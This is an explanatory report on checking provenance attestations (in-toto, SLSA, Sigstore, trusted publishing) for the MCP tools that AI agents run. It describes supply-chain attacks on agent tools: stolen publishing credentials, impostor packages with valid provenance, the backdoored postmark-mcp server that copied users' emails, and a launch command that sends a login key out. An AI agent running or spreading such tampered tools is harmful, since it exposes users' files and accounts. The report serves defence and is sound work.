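# Provenance attestations as a mandatory check on the tools AI agents run

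## Agent tools, how they are installed, and what validating them would mean

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source code a piece of software was built from, on which build system, and under whose account. Several software registries already publish these records for ordinary packages. One proposal would also require them for the tools that AI agents run. An AI agent is a language model that acts through other programs, called tools, for example to read files, query databases or send mail. Strangers wrote many of these tools, and the agent's user rarely reads the code. Under the proposal, the application that runs the agent would start a tool only after checking that the tool's record matches the expected source and builder. This validation would confirm where the tool came from but would not establish that it is safe.

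Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside programs. In July 2026, the project that maintains MCP counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at more than 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. Build systems download the same library repeatedly, so these numbers are a better guide to how much developers build on MCP than to how many people use it.

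### Hosts, clients, servers and tools

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* defines the parts of MCP. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that offers the agent tools, which are functions the model can call. The host creates a client for each server, a component that maintains the connection to that server.

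Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it accepts. The client requests this information from the server, and the host passes it to the model. When the model picks a tool, such as a weather lookup for New York, the client sends the call, the server runs the tool's code, and the result goes back to the model. The model chooses a tool by its description, without receiving the code that will run.

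Servers come in two kinds. A local server runs on the user's computer, where the host starts it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the standard input and output streams (stdio). In its installation tutorial, the Model Context Protocol project warns that such a server has the user's account permissions and can do anything to files that the user could do by hand. The tutorial's example is a file-management server whose launch command lists the folders it may access. That list is only an argument passed to the server, so a malicious server can ignore it.

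A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, and the client reaches it over the web. Sentry, which sells error monitoring, runs one for its customers. The user downloads nothing, so has no file to check. A remote server cannot read the user's disk directly, but its operator receives whatever the agent sends and whatever account access the user has granted. The operator can also change the program at any time.

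### From the author's repository to the launch command

The Model Context Protocol project's guide for publishers uses the example of a small weather server written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. The server reaches a user's machine in five stages, and someone can substitute code at each of them.

1. The author keeps the source in a public repository on GitHub. Anyone with permission to push changes there can alter what the next release will contain.
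2. A build script turns the TypeScript into the JavaScript that will run, either on the author's laptop or on a hosted build service. Malware on that machine, or a tampered build script, can add code that appears nowhere in the repository.
3. The author uploads the package to npm, the main registry for JavaScript. npm recognises the author by a credential, so a thief who holds the credential can upload anything under the author's name. The package does carry the address of its source repository, but the author simply types that address into a file. It proves nothing about where the uploaded code came from.
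4. The author may also list the server in the MCP Registry. This registry holds no code, only Model Context Protocol metadata that points to npm, to PyPI (the equivalent for Python) or to Docker Hub.
5. The user's host runs a launch command, which fetches the package and starts it. An attacker who can get a different command into the host's configuration does not need to touch the package at all.

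The MCP Registry makes one check at the fourth stage. For an npm package, it looks for a line in the package that repeats the server's registry name; for a PyPI package, according to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, it looks for a similar string in the README file. This stops a stranger from listing someone else's package as their own. It does little against someone who has stolen the npm credential, because they can copy the line into a malicious release. The Model Context Protocol project advises users who find a malicious server to report it first to the underlying package registry, which makes sense because that registry hosts the files.

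The launch command deserves a closer look. For the file-management server in the tutorial it begins like this:

`npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem`

Here npx downloads and runs an npm package, and "-y" accepts the install prompt in advance. The command gives a package name but no version, so the user has not chosen which release will run. The package may also depend on other packages, each with its own author, build and upload. Python servers work in much the same way. *The State of MCP Registries*, by the software security company SafeDep, gives the example of a server that the host starts with "uvx mcp-server-fetch", again with no version. It also shows the kind of link that installs a server in the code editor Cursor with one click. The link encodes the configuration, so nobody could tell by looking at it what it will set up.

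### What MCP requires today

One-click links prompted MCP's only firm rule on installing local servers. Delimarsky (2025) observed in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* that a client could run a command hidden in such a link without showing it to the user. The proposal, SEP-1024, requires the client to display a consent dialog before it runs any command to install or configure a local server by one click. The dialog must show the exact command with all its arguments and warn that running it may be dangerous. The client may run the command only if the user approves. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had similar dialogs.

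The Model Context Protocol's index of proposals, *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, listed SEP-1024 as "Final" in May 2026. By the index's definition, a final proposal has a complete reference implementation, meaning working code for others to copy, but SEP-1024 has only "N/A" under that heading. The omission is partly a formality, since two major editors already had dialogs, but it leaves developers of other hosts with no shared code to start from.

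The rule is in the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a guidance document that accompanies the specification. As of mid-July 2026, the guidance required consent ("must") but only recommended ("should") running the server in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. In internet standards, developers may set aside a "should" for good reason.

The specification released on 28 July 2026 added no check on code. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major changes and twelve minor ones, none of which deals with signatures, provenance or the installation of local servers. Most concern how messages travel between client and server, and several tighten how a client obtains access to a remote service. A server may report its name and version with each result, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), nobody verifies that report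 and developers should not base security decisions on it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse any tool call.

The July 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification describes tools as "arbitrary code execution" and states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The scope of the project's Security Interest Group includes server identity and attestation, but the draft contains no attestation requirements.

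The consent rule covers only one-click installation. It does not apply when users paste the launch command into a configuration file by hand, as the project's own tutorial instructs. It also does not apply to servers that users installed before their client adopted the dialog.

### Why consent to a command does not validate the code

The dialog does help when the launch command itself is malicious. The best-practices guidance gives an example of a command that starts a package and then sends the user's private login key to an outside address. Someone who reads the whole command could notice the second part and refuse. But the guidance lists a malicious payload inside the server itself as a separate attack. In that case, the dialog shows a package name that looks the same whether or not the package is malicious, so even the most careful user can't detect the attack from the dialog.

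The other difficulty is that the user consents once, but the host runs the command each time it starts the server. If the author, or someone who has stolen the author's credential, publishes a new release, a later launch may fetch it even though the command has not changed. Putting a version number in the command would reduce this risk, because npm does not let publishers overwrite a released version, but it would not show where that version came from.

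Delimarsky argues that the dialog addresses supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software before it reaches the user, because it lets users see the installation command. This claims too much, since the command names the package but does not show whether its contents have been tampered with. Delimarsky is more persuasive on the proposal's limits: users may approve malicious commands despite the warning, attackers may write commands that look legitimate, and clients may implement the dialog badly. The proposal recommends signatures and sandboxing as additional layers but requires neither.

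### Digests, lock files, signatures and attestations

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file; if a single byte of the file changes, so does the digest. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project already requires MCP Registry listings to include the bundle's digest when a server comes as a single bundle file. The client checks the downloaded bundle against this digest, but the registry does not.

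A lock file is a list of the exact package versions a project uses, usually with their digests, so that later installations either get the same files or fail. Digests and lock files are good at detecting changes, but they don't show where a package came from. A developer who creates a lock file while a malicious release is current will pin the malware along with everything else.

A signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute over some data, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. An attestation is a signed statement about a file, which it identifies by digest. Provenance is an attestation about the source a file was built from and how it was built. Most provenance follows formats from the projects in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). A registry is a service that lists or distributes packages, and users often find attestations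 there too.

For the weather server, a provenance attestation might state that GitHub's build service produced the package with a given digest from a given revision of the author's repository. A checker would compute the digest of the downloaded file, match it to the one in the attestation, check the signature, and compare the repository with the one it expected. The repository address that the author typed into the package offers no such assurance, because only the author vouches for it.

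### Four threats

Attacks on agent tools have already happened. mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026* calls a backdoor in postmark-mcp the first confirmed case of a malicious MCP package in real use. Four threats cover most of the ways bad code could reach an agent.

- **Stolen publishing credentials.** Someone obtains the author's npm or PyPI password or token and uploads a release of their own. The source repository stays as it was.
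- **A compromised build.** The source is clean and the upload comes from the right account, but an attacker has altered the build system, or something the build loads, and the finished package contains extra code.
- **A malicious author.** The person who controls the source, the build and the account intends harm.
- **A change made after approval.** A user or a company reviews a tool and allows it, and the tool then becomes something else. For a local server this takes a new release. The operator of a remote server can do it without any download, and can also rewrite the tool descriptions that the model reads, since MCP allows a server's set of tools to change over time.

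The last of these overlaps with the others, because the change may come from a thief, a compromised build or the author. It needs its own name because it gets past any check that is run only once.

Provenance protects against some of these threats better than others. A thief who uploads from a private laptop will have trouble producing a record from the author's usual build service, but a malicious author gets a genuine record with no extra effort.

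### What an enforceable rule needs

A rule that agents may run only validated tools needs four things before anyone can enforce it.

A mandatory check is practical only if most of the tools people want to use come with attestations. If only one tool in ten had one, a strict checker would block the other nine, and users would soon switch it off.

The checker also needs to compare the evidence with a record, made in advance, of which repository and builder the package should come from. A valid signature shows only that somebody signed the package, and an attacker can sign one built from their own repository. Creating that record is manageable for a tool that a company has used for a year, but much harder for one that the agent's user found five minutes ago.

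The checker must refuse tools by default. If it lets a tool through when the attestation is missing, an attacker will leave the attestation out. If it only shows a warning that the user can dismiss, the decision is left to the user, as it is with a consent dialog. The checker must also run before any of the package's code does, and again whenever the code changes.

Finally, someone must have the power to require the checker. The MCP project can publish a requirement, but it says it cannot enforce its security principles through the protocol. The company behind a host can build a check into its product, and an employer can impose one on the machines it manages. Neither has much reason to go first. Tool authors gain little by producing evidence that nobody checks, and a host that rejects most tools for lack of evidence will lose users to one that accepts them.

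## How a provenance attestation is made and signed

A typical provenance attestation combines a record in the in-toto format with a Sigstore signature. SLSA specifies what the record must contain and how hard it must be to forge. The original in-toto design required far more evidence than package registries publish today, so it gives a good idea of what a complete record would look like.

### Layouts and links

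In *in-toto*, Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) wanted to let users check everything that happened to a program between the author's repository and the user's machine. Earlier defences protected individual steps but left gaps between them. In an attack on the Linux Mint operating system, for example, intruders broke into a web server and sent users to an altered disk image. The packages inside the image were all signed, but nobody verified the image itself. Within a couple of hours, the attackers had a network of about a hundred hijacked machines.

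Under in-toto, the project's owner writes and signs a file called the layout. It lists the steps that lead to a release, the public keys of the people or machines that may perform each step, and the files that each step may use and produce. It can also set a threshold, requiring several parties to perform the same step and report the same result. Whoever performs a step signs a link, which records the command they ran and the digest of every input and output file.

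The paper's example is a small program, foo, with three steps. The "tag" step releases a source file, foo.c, and a translation file. The "build" step compiles foo.c into the program, and the "package" step bundles the program with the translation. For the build step, the layout contains a rule that amounts to this:

`MATCH foo.c WITH PRODUCTS FROM tag`

To apply the rule, the user's installer compares the digest of foo.c recorded as an input in the build link with the one recorded as an output in the tag link. If someone swapped the file between the two steps, the digests differ and the check fails. Other rules limit which files a step may create, change or delete, and the paper recommends ending each list with a rule that forbids everything else.

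Before applying these rules, the installer confirms that the owner signed the layout, that the layout has not expired, and that every step has enough links signed with permitted keys. It may then run inspections, which are extra checks on the finished package, such as unpacking the archive to confirm that it contains only files from the tagged source.

Someone who steals the build machine's key can forge the build link, but not the links for tagging or packaging. Stealing the owner's key is much worse, because the thief can write a new layout and approve any software. The paper therefore advises owners to keep that key offline. Users also need a reliable way to get the owner's public key, and in-toto leaves that to other systems.

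### The 2019 test against past attacks

To test the design, Torres-Arias and colleagues collected 30 supply-chain breaches from January 2010 to January 2019 and asked whether the same attacks would have worked against three organisations that used in-toto. They worked out from public accounts what access each attacker had, or probably had, and reasoned from there without re-running the attacks.

The three deployments differed in how much they demanded:

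- **Debian**, a Linux distribution, had several institutions rebuild its packages independently. The user's installer could require a minimum number of them to get the same result.
- **Control Plane** used in-toto for kubesec, a program that checks the configuration of cloud software. It set no thresholds.
- **Datadog**, a monitoring company, used it for plug-ins. Developers signed the source with a hardware key, and the installer confirmed that each package contained exactly that source.

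In 23 of the 30 cases the attackers had no signing key, and all three deployments would have caught the attacks. The other seven cases involved a stolen key, or in one case a key that the researchers assumed was stolen. Datadog's deployment would have caught all seven, Debian's would have caught four, and Control Plane's would have caught two, which brings their totals to 100%, 90% and 83% of the 30 cases.

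Control Plane would have missed all five of the more sophisticated attacks. In one, attackers put a backdoor into a build of the clean-up program CCleaner, and users downloaded that build more than two million times. Control Plane set no threshold, so one stolen key was enough to forge a step.

These numbers are a best case. The designers of in-toto classified the attacks themselves, with hindsight, and assumed that every project had a careful layout and that every user's installer checked it. They also assumed that a failed check would stop the attack, although they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that someone installing software on a test machine might ignore the warning. Their basic threat model excludes rogue developers, so it doesn't cover a malicious author who owns the layout and can sign one that permits the malware.

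The computing overhead was modest. In Datadog's package repository, in-toto data took up about 19% of the storage, and checking it added less than 0.6 seconds to each installation. The bigger burden is probably the work of writing and updating a layout for each project, which the paper did not measure.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts in-toto, gave the project its highest maturity rating, "graduation," in April 2025 (CNCF, 2025). Package registries, however, have mostly adopted in-toto's format for a single signed record, not its layouts.

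### The attestation format

A plain signature on a file conveys one claim, and the signer and the checker must agree beforehand what that claim is. In SLSA's *Software attestations*, for example, the signature might mean "I made this" or "this is fit for use". An attestation includes the claim in writing, so one key can sign many kinds of claim without confusion.

A provenance attestation has three layers. The outer layer is an envelope, usually in the DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) format. According to JFrog's *Evidence Envelope*, a manual for a commercial package store, the envelope holds the encoded content, a label for the content's type, and the signatures. The next layer is the statement, which identifies the files concerned and the type of claim. The innermost layer is the predicate, which is the claim itself, and its fields depend on the claim's type.

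Suppose the author of the weather server from the earlier example publishes version 2.1.0 on npm under the invented name "harbour-weather-mcp". GitHub Actions, GitHub's hosted build service, builds it by running a script that the author keeps in the repository, known as a workflow. The statement might look like this, with short labels in place of the full web addresses that a real one contains:

```
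{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "pkg:npm/harbour-weather-mcp@2.1.0",
    "digest": { "sha512": "9f2c41..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "GitHub Actions workflow v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "workflow": {
          "repository": "harbour-weather/mcp-server",
          "ref": "refs/tags/v2.1.0",
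          "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml"
        }
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "harbour-weather/mcp-server",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "4be07d..." }
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "GitHub-hosted runner" }
    }
  }
}
```

- `subject` identifies the package archive. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* matches a subject to a file purely by digest, and the name is an optional label. If someone renames the archive, the attestation still applies to it.
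- `predicateType` determines how to read the rest. A statement about test results would have a different type here and different fields below.
- `buildType` identifies the kind of build, and so what the parameters mean.
- `externalParameters` contains the choices of whoever started the build: the repository, the release tag and the workflow file. The SLSA definition treats these values as untrusted and requires someone to check them later. If an attacker had GitHub build an altered copy of the repository, the copy's address would appear in this field.
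- `resolvedDependencies` gives the exact commit, meaning the saved revision of the source, that the build used. This matters because the author can move a tag to another commit. The field may also list other files that the build downloaded, but SLSA asks only for best effort, so a short list does not prove that the build fetched nothing else.
- `builder.id` identifies the build platform. Anyone who relies on the statement is trusting that platform, including its hardware and staff, to have run the build faithfully and recorded it correctly.

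### What a single statement leaves out

Provenance covers one step of the release. SLSA (2023) published an example by two in-toto maintainers in which a single release has six attestations, recording the source checkout, a code review, a test run, the build, the files and network connections the build used, and the compiler's settings. Only the build record is SLSA provenance. A reader of the statement for harbour-weather-mcp learns which commit went into the package, but not whether anyone reviewed or tested that commit. They could search GitHub for a review of the commit, but an installer could not rely on finding one in a standard form.

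The larger difference is that provenance contains no rules. In a layout, the owner specifies in advance which steps must happen and which keys may sign for them. A provenance statement only records what happened, so the expected repository must come from elsewhere. In the maintainers' example, a layout still sets such expectations. The user's software checks all six records against the layout and, if they pass, can issue a short signed summary of the result. The new kind of layout that would handle all these record types was still under development when the maintainers wrote.

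### How Sigstore signs the statement

With older signing schemes, authors had to look after a private key for years, and users had to find out which key belonged to whom. PyPI gave up on one such scheme, PGP signatures, in May 2023. Sigstore ties each signature to an identity and uses a key that exists only briefly. For an npm package built on GitHub Actions, GitHub's *Details on npm provenance* describes the following sequence:

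1. The npm client, running inside the workflow, writes the provenance statement from information in the build environment.
2. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short-lived credential, in a standard format called OpenID Connect, with which GitHub vouches that the request comes from a particular workflow in a particular repository.
3. The client creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with proof that it holds the private key.
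4. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that links the public key to the workflow's identity. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
5. The client signs the statement with the private key, uploads the result to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, and deletes the keys.
6. The client sends the package, the signed statement and the certificate to npm.

A user may install the package a year later, long after the certificate has expired. The log entry solves this by showing that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. This evidence depends on Rekor's clock, and according to Sigstore's *Security model*, the log's operator could fake a timestamp over a short period more easily than over a long one. Rekor signs its timestamps so that any change can be detected, but the log can be trusted in the long term only if somebody monitors it.

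Fulcio accepts a valid token from a recognised provider as sufficient proof of identity. An outsider cannot get a token for the weather server's release workflow, but someone who can run code inside that workflow, with permission to request a token, can get a genuine certificate in the workflow's name. Sigstore also publishes the certificates in an append-only log, so a project can find any it did not expect if it checks the log.

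The repository now appears in both the statement and the certificate, and the certificate is the better evidence. GitHub warns that a build can falsify the statement by changing environment variables before the npm client reads them. The build cannot change the certificate's details, because Fulcio takes those from GitHub's token. The npm registry compares the statement with the certificate before it accepts an upload. It also confirms that the build ran on a cloud machine from a public repository, and that the package's name, version and digest match the statement.

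npm also compares the certificate with the repository address that the author typed into the package, and rejects the upload if the two differ.

### Trusted publishing

The same kind of identity token can replace the stored credential used to upload releases, which a thief could steal. With trusted publishing, the author tells the registry once which repository and workflow may publish a package. At each release, the workflow presents its identity token and the registry returns a short-lived upload credential. PyPI introduced this in April 2023, and npm made it generally available in July 2025.

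Trusted publishing, which controls who can upload, is often used together with attestations, which leave evidence that others can check. Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped PyPI build both features, explains in *Attestations* that the upload token cannot serve as that evidence because PyPI has to keep it secret. If PyPI published only the details from the token, users would have to trust that PyPI had reported them accurately. A Sigstore certificate contains the same details in a form that anyone can verify.

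Both registries now create attestations by default for most authors who use trusted publishing, but attestations and trusted publishing are separate features. For example, according to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), npm has accepted trusted publishing from the build service CircleCI since April 2026, but those releases get no provenance.

Trusted publishing also makes the workflow a more valuable target. Nesbitt points out that the workflow's identity is now the publishing credential, so an attacker who controls the workflow can publish under the author's name. A 2026 report found a weakness in npm's settings, which identified an approved repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. This is risky if someone else takes over the name. npm now cancels any configuration that stays unvalidated for 48 hours.

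### Build provenance and publish attestations

Registries publish two kinds of records called "attestations". Build provenance, as in the example above, links a file to a source commit and a build. A publish attestation records who uploaded the file, or that the registry accepted it, but not how the file was built.

npm issues both for each version that has provenance. The workflow signs the build provenance through Sigstore, and the registry signs a publish attestation with its own key to confirm that it accepted that version from an authorised user.

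PyPI mainly issues publish attestations. They name the trusted publisher that uploaded the file, and the publisher's workflow signs them. Nesbitt looked up the main file of version 26.2.2 of pip, Python's standard installer, and found one publish attestation and no SLSA build provenance.

A publish attestation is still useful because the certificate behind it identifies the repository and workflow. A release that a thief uploaded from a laptop would not have this attestation. But a workflow can upload a file it did not build. If the weather server's author compiled a Python version at home and had a workflow upload it to PyPI, the publish attestation would be accurate but would contain no information about the home computer.

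Trail of Bits calls PyPI's records "build provenance" in one place and compares the underlying identity data to "publish provenance" in another. The second term fits better. The difference matters when drafting a rule for agent tools, many of which are Python packages. For example, pip would pass a rule that requires "an attestation" but fail one that requires SLSA build provenance.

### The SLSA Build levels

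Two statements with identical fields can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how easily someone could have forged them. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification grades this in its Build track:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit |
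| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps signing keys away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

Provenance at L1 is trivial to forge. Forging it at L2 requires a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. According to the specification, this should mainly deter unsophisticated attackers and people who could lose their jobs or face legal consequences. Forging it at L3 requires exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond most attackers.

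Isolation at L3 means that builds running at the same time must not be able to affect each other, a build must not leave behind anything that influences the next one, and a build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses. These rules apply even between builds of the same project. Without them, a minor job in the weather server's repository, such as one that tests outside contributions, might be able to slip code into the official release.

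When npm provenance appeared in 2023, engineers from Google and GitHub rated it Build L2 in a post on the SLSA blog. That rating fits GitHub's own warning about environment variables, because L3 requires the platform to generate or verify every field except the names and digests of the output files, and to do so where the build's steps can't interfere. People began to dispute the right level for such provenance after attackers published malicious releases of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries.

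L3, named "Hardened builds", protects a well-intentioned build from outside interference, but the author's own build script can still download and run anything. The level also applies to one package and not to its dependencies, so an L3 weather server could include a dozen packages with no provenance. SLSA excludes dependencies to keep the levels achievable, since otherwise no project could reach a level until all its dependencies had. An early draft had a stricter fourth level that required fixed dependencies, builds without undeclared inputs, and a complete list of inputs in the provenance. Version 1.2 mentions these only as ideas for the future.

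### The Source track

The Build levels don't check whether the commit is safe to build. If an attacker uses a stolen GitHub account to add malware to the weather server's repository, an L3 build will turn it into a package with accurate provenance. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source track for what happens before the build, with attestations that describe how each revision was created. Level 2 of the track focuses on the history and provenance of revisions, and level 3 on whether the repository enforced its technical controls continuously.

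SLSA (2025) describes a project called Fritoto, in which each commit gets its own source attestations confirming that the repository's security controls were in place when the change went in. The release workflow first checks that the commit reached at least Source level 3. This restores some of what a full in-toto layout offered, because the evidence now covers two stages of the process and a written policy connects them.

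The repository's owner alone decides how changes are accepted. A company might require two people to approve every change to the weather server, and source attestations could then show that this happened. A lone author has nobody else to review changes, and can set rules that allow their own changes without review.

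## How a verifier decides whether to accept an attestation

An attestation offers no protection unless a program, called the verifier, checks it and acts on the result. The verifier needs two kinds of information that it can't take from the attestation. The first is its roots of trust, the list of signers and build platforms it trusts, which is usually the same for every package. The second is a set of expectations for the particular package, such as the repository it should come from.

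### The procedure

The steps below follow *Build*, SLSA's guidance on verifying artifacts. Suppose a host is about to start version 2.1.0 of the invented weather server, harbour-weather-mcp, and has downloaded the package and its provenance.

1. **Check the signature.** The verifier checks the signature on the envelope against its roots of trust. An attacker might build from their own repository and then edit the record to name the author's. The edit breaks the signature.
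2. **Match the digest.** The verifier computes the digest of the downloaded archive and compares it with the `subject` field. This catches someone who alters a package and uploads it again with the original provenance.
3. **Check the type of statement.** The `predicateType` field must identify SLSA provenance. A signed test report about the same file would not show where the file came from.
4. **Decide how far to trust the builder.** The verifier looks up the signer and the `builder.id` field together in its roots of trust and finds the highest SLSA Build level it will credit. The pairing matters because GitHub may sign for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build. A builder may also claim level 3 while the verifier credits it with only level 2. Unlisted builders count as level 1, where forgery is trivial, so the verifier needs a minimum level as well.
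5. **Compare the contents with expectations.** The verifier compares the builder, the source repository, the build type and the external parameters with the values it expects. For the weather server, these include the repository `harbour-weather/mcp-server` and the workflow file `release.yml`. It should reject any parameter it does not recognise.
6. **Check the dependencies, if desired.** The verifier can repeat the procedure for the inputs listed in the provenance. It has to stop somewhere, because some of them, such as the compiler that built the compiler, will have no provenance.

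The fifth step takes the most work to set up. SLSA assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but cannot change the official source. Its examples of what this attacker could still do are building from an unprotected experimental branch, running a debugging workflow instead of the release workflow, and passing the compiler a setting that changes what the program does. A verifier that checks only the repository would miss all three.

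Some expected values have to be flexible. The weather server's release tag changes with every version, so its verifier might accept any tag that starts with "v", provided that only maintainers can create such tags. Other values, such as a full list of build commands, are impractical to check because the expected list would need constant updating. SLSA recommends keeping the commands in a file in the source repository, so that the verifier only has to check the repository's address.

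### When an attestation is missing

Under SLSA, a verifier that requires provenance should reject a package without it. It should also reject the package when it cannot download the attestation, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the check just by blocking the connection.

If a registry stops serving attestations, strict verifiers will refuse good packages, and SLSA lists this among the problems it does not address. Saving copies of attestations helps, since GitHub's command-line verifier can check a file against an attestation stored on disk, according to its manual, *gh attestation verify*.

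A file may also have several attestations, some of them invalid. GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* explains that the company's verifier accepts the file if at least one passes, so that nobody can block a legitimate release by attaching a malformed record to it. The drawback is that nobody can withdraw approval by adding a record. If the weather server's author discovers a backdoor in version 2.1.0, a signed warning will not make this verifier reject it. The author would have to get the registry to remove the release, or users would have to block it themselves.

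### Checking a real package

Sigstore's *cosign Verification of npm Provenance, GitHub Artifact Attestations, and Homebrew Provenance* demonstrates the procedure with Sigstore's tool, cosign, on version 7.6.3 of the npm package semver. The user downloads the archive and its attestations, then extracts the build provenance from npm's response, which also contains npm's publish attestation. The user then runs cosign with options that require a certificate based on a GitHub identity token and issued to the `release-integration.yml` workflow in the repository `npm/node-semver`, and cosign prints "Verified OK".

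That command covers only part of the fifth step. It doesn't specify expected values for the parameters inside the statement, and its pattern for the workflow's identity is open-ended, so a run from any branch or tag would match. The same post's example for Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, is stricter because it requires the workflow to have run from the master branch.

GitHub's verifier won't run unless the user gives an expected repository or owner. Naming only the owner is a looser check, since it allows attestations from any repository belonging to that organisation. Users can also require a particular branch or tag and reject builds from machines that GitHub does not host.

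If the weather server's author builds with a shared workflow that someone else maintains, the certificate identifies that workflow as the signer. Every project that uses the workflow has the same signer, so the verifier must check the source repository separately.

### An impostor with valid provenance

Suppose an impostor copies the weather server's public code into a new repository, `harbour-weather-tools/mcp-server`, and adds a line that sends the user's data to their own server. They build it with GitHub Actions and publish it on npm as `harbour-weather-server`. The repository is theirs, so GitHub gives their workflow a genuine identity token and Sigstore issues a genuine certificate. npm accepts the upload because the repository in the certificate matches the one the impostor named in the package.

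| Check | What the verifier finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid, from a recognised signer | Pass |
| Digest | Matches the downloaded archive | Pass |
| Type of statement | SLSA build provenance | Pass |
| Builder | GitHub-hosted runner, as for the real server | Pass |
| Source repository | `harbour-weather-tools/mcp-server` instead of `harbour-weather/mcp-server` | **Fail** |

A verifier that only checked whether a valid attestation exists would stop after the fourth row and start the impostor's program. Checking the repository exposes the impostor, who cannot get provenance that names a repository they do not control. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) recommends requiring an expected builder instead of accepting any valid attestation, but that would not help here because the impostor uses the same builder as the author.

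The last check works only if the verifier knows which repository to expect, and it usually looks that up by package name. If a company has ruled that its weather tool must come from `harbour-weather/mcp-server`, the impostor's package fails the check. But if the agent supplies the impostor's package name, `harbour-weather-server`, and the verifier looks up the repository declared for that name, it will find the impostor's repository and accept the package.

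SLSA provenance checks can stop dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the same name as a company's internal one and waits for a misconfigured computer to fetch it. The checks work because the company already has an expectation for the provenance of any package with that name. SLSA does not currently address typosquatting, in which the attacker picks a name that resembles the real one.

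A verifier could catch an impostor package by checking its provenance against an expected repository chosen independently of the package. For example, someone copied a legitimate GitHub project called postmark-mcp, an MCP server for the email service Postmark, and published the copy on npm under the same name. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reported that it had 1,500 downloads a week. Postmark had not published its own server on npm, so users had no official package there to compare it with. A verifier that required provenance from the legitimate project's repository would have rejected the copy from its first version, even if the impostor had supplied valid provenance for their own repository.

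### Where expectations come from

The simplest way for a verifier to learn which repository to expect is from the publisher. ONNX, which maintains a common format for machine-learning models, tells users of its Python package to expect the repository `onnx/onnx` and gives them a command to check it. This works for users who already know which website belongs to ONNX. However, an impostor can publish equally clear instructions for their own repository, and an intruder who can edit the real instructions can change which repository they name. SLSA recommends preventing any one person from changing a publisher's declared expectations, for example by requiring a second person's approval.

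The programming language Go doesn't need a separate declaration because a package's name is the location of its source repository. An attacker therefore has to get the user to ask for the wrong name.

Registries can also store expectations. According to PyPI's *Attestation internals*, PyPI expects the identity that signed an attestation to match the project's registered trusted publisher. SLSA recommends checking at upload wherever possible because this benefits all of a registry's users at once. But a project's own maintainers set its trusted publisher, so an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account may be able to register a different repository. An attacker who compromises the registry itself could replace both the package and the expectation. Users are protected against a compromised registry only if they check attestations themselves, using expectations obtained elsewhere.

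Listings of MCP servers are an even weaker source for the expected repository. Straiker, an AI security company, found that attackers had listed a malicious copy of an MCP server for the health tracker Oura in legitimate MCP registries. The attackers created at least five fake GitHub accounts and used them to build a network of copied repositories. To make the project look credible, they listed these accounts as contributors, but they left out the original author. A verifier that took its expected repository from such a listing would have accepted the attackers' version.

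Consumers can also keep their own list of expected publishers. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes a Python lock file that records each package's publisher, including the repository and workflow. Since it can also fix the exact files by digest, the publisher's details are most useful when somebody updates the lock file. If those details change or disappear, the reviewer has a reason to stop, so an attacker would have to get the altered entry past review. The first entry is the weak point, because a developer who generated it from the registry has only copied the publisher listed there.

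Few people want to look up the right repository for every package. *Ideas for client side package provenance checks*, a discussion on Python's community forum, includes a proposal for organisations to share lists of publishers they trust. The Python Software Foundation could supply a default list and charge publishers to cover the cost of checking them. A list's maintainer could add a false entry, by mistake or on purpose, which would affect everyone who relied on the list.

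Another proposal in the discussion would let users name the publisher when they install a package, for example with `pip install 'azure-cli from microsoft'`. Users who typed only the package name would get no warning if the package was unofficial. One participant pointed out that organisation names can change or lapse, which would break the rule for packages that depended on it.

Trust on first use needs no list of trusted identities. The verifier accepts the first identity it sees for a package and flags any later change. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* gives the example of a package, `sampleproject`, that a user first receives from the repository `pypa/sampleproject`. If a later release comes from `pypa/evil-sampleproject`, or has no attestation, the user's software can detect the difference.

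Whoever publishes that first version sets what later versions are checked against. The postmark-mcp impostor released 15 versions before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. If the impostor had signed every release from the same repository, trust on first use would have accepted the backdoored version. The method also raises false alarms, because honest projects sometimes move to a new repository or change how they build. Asking the user to approve each new publisher would be "very noisy and confusing for new users", according to the forum discussion. An agent that uses an unfamiliar tool for a single task has no earlier release to compare it with.

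### Verification summary attestations

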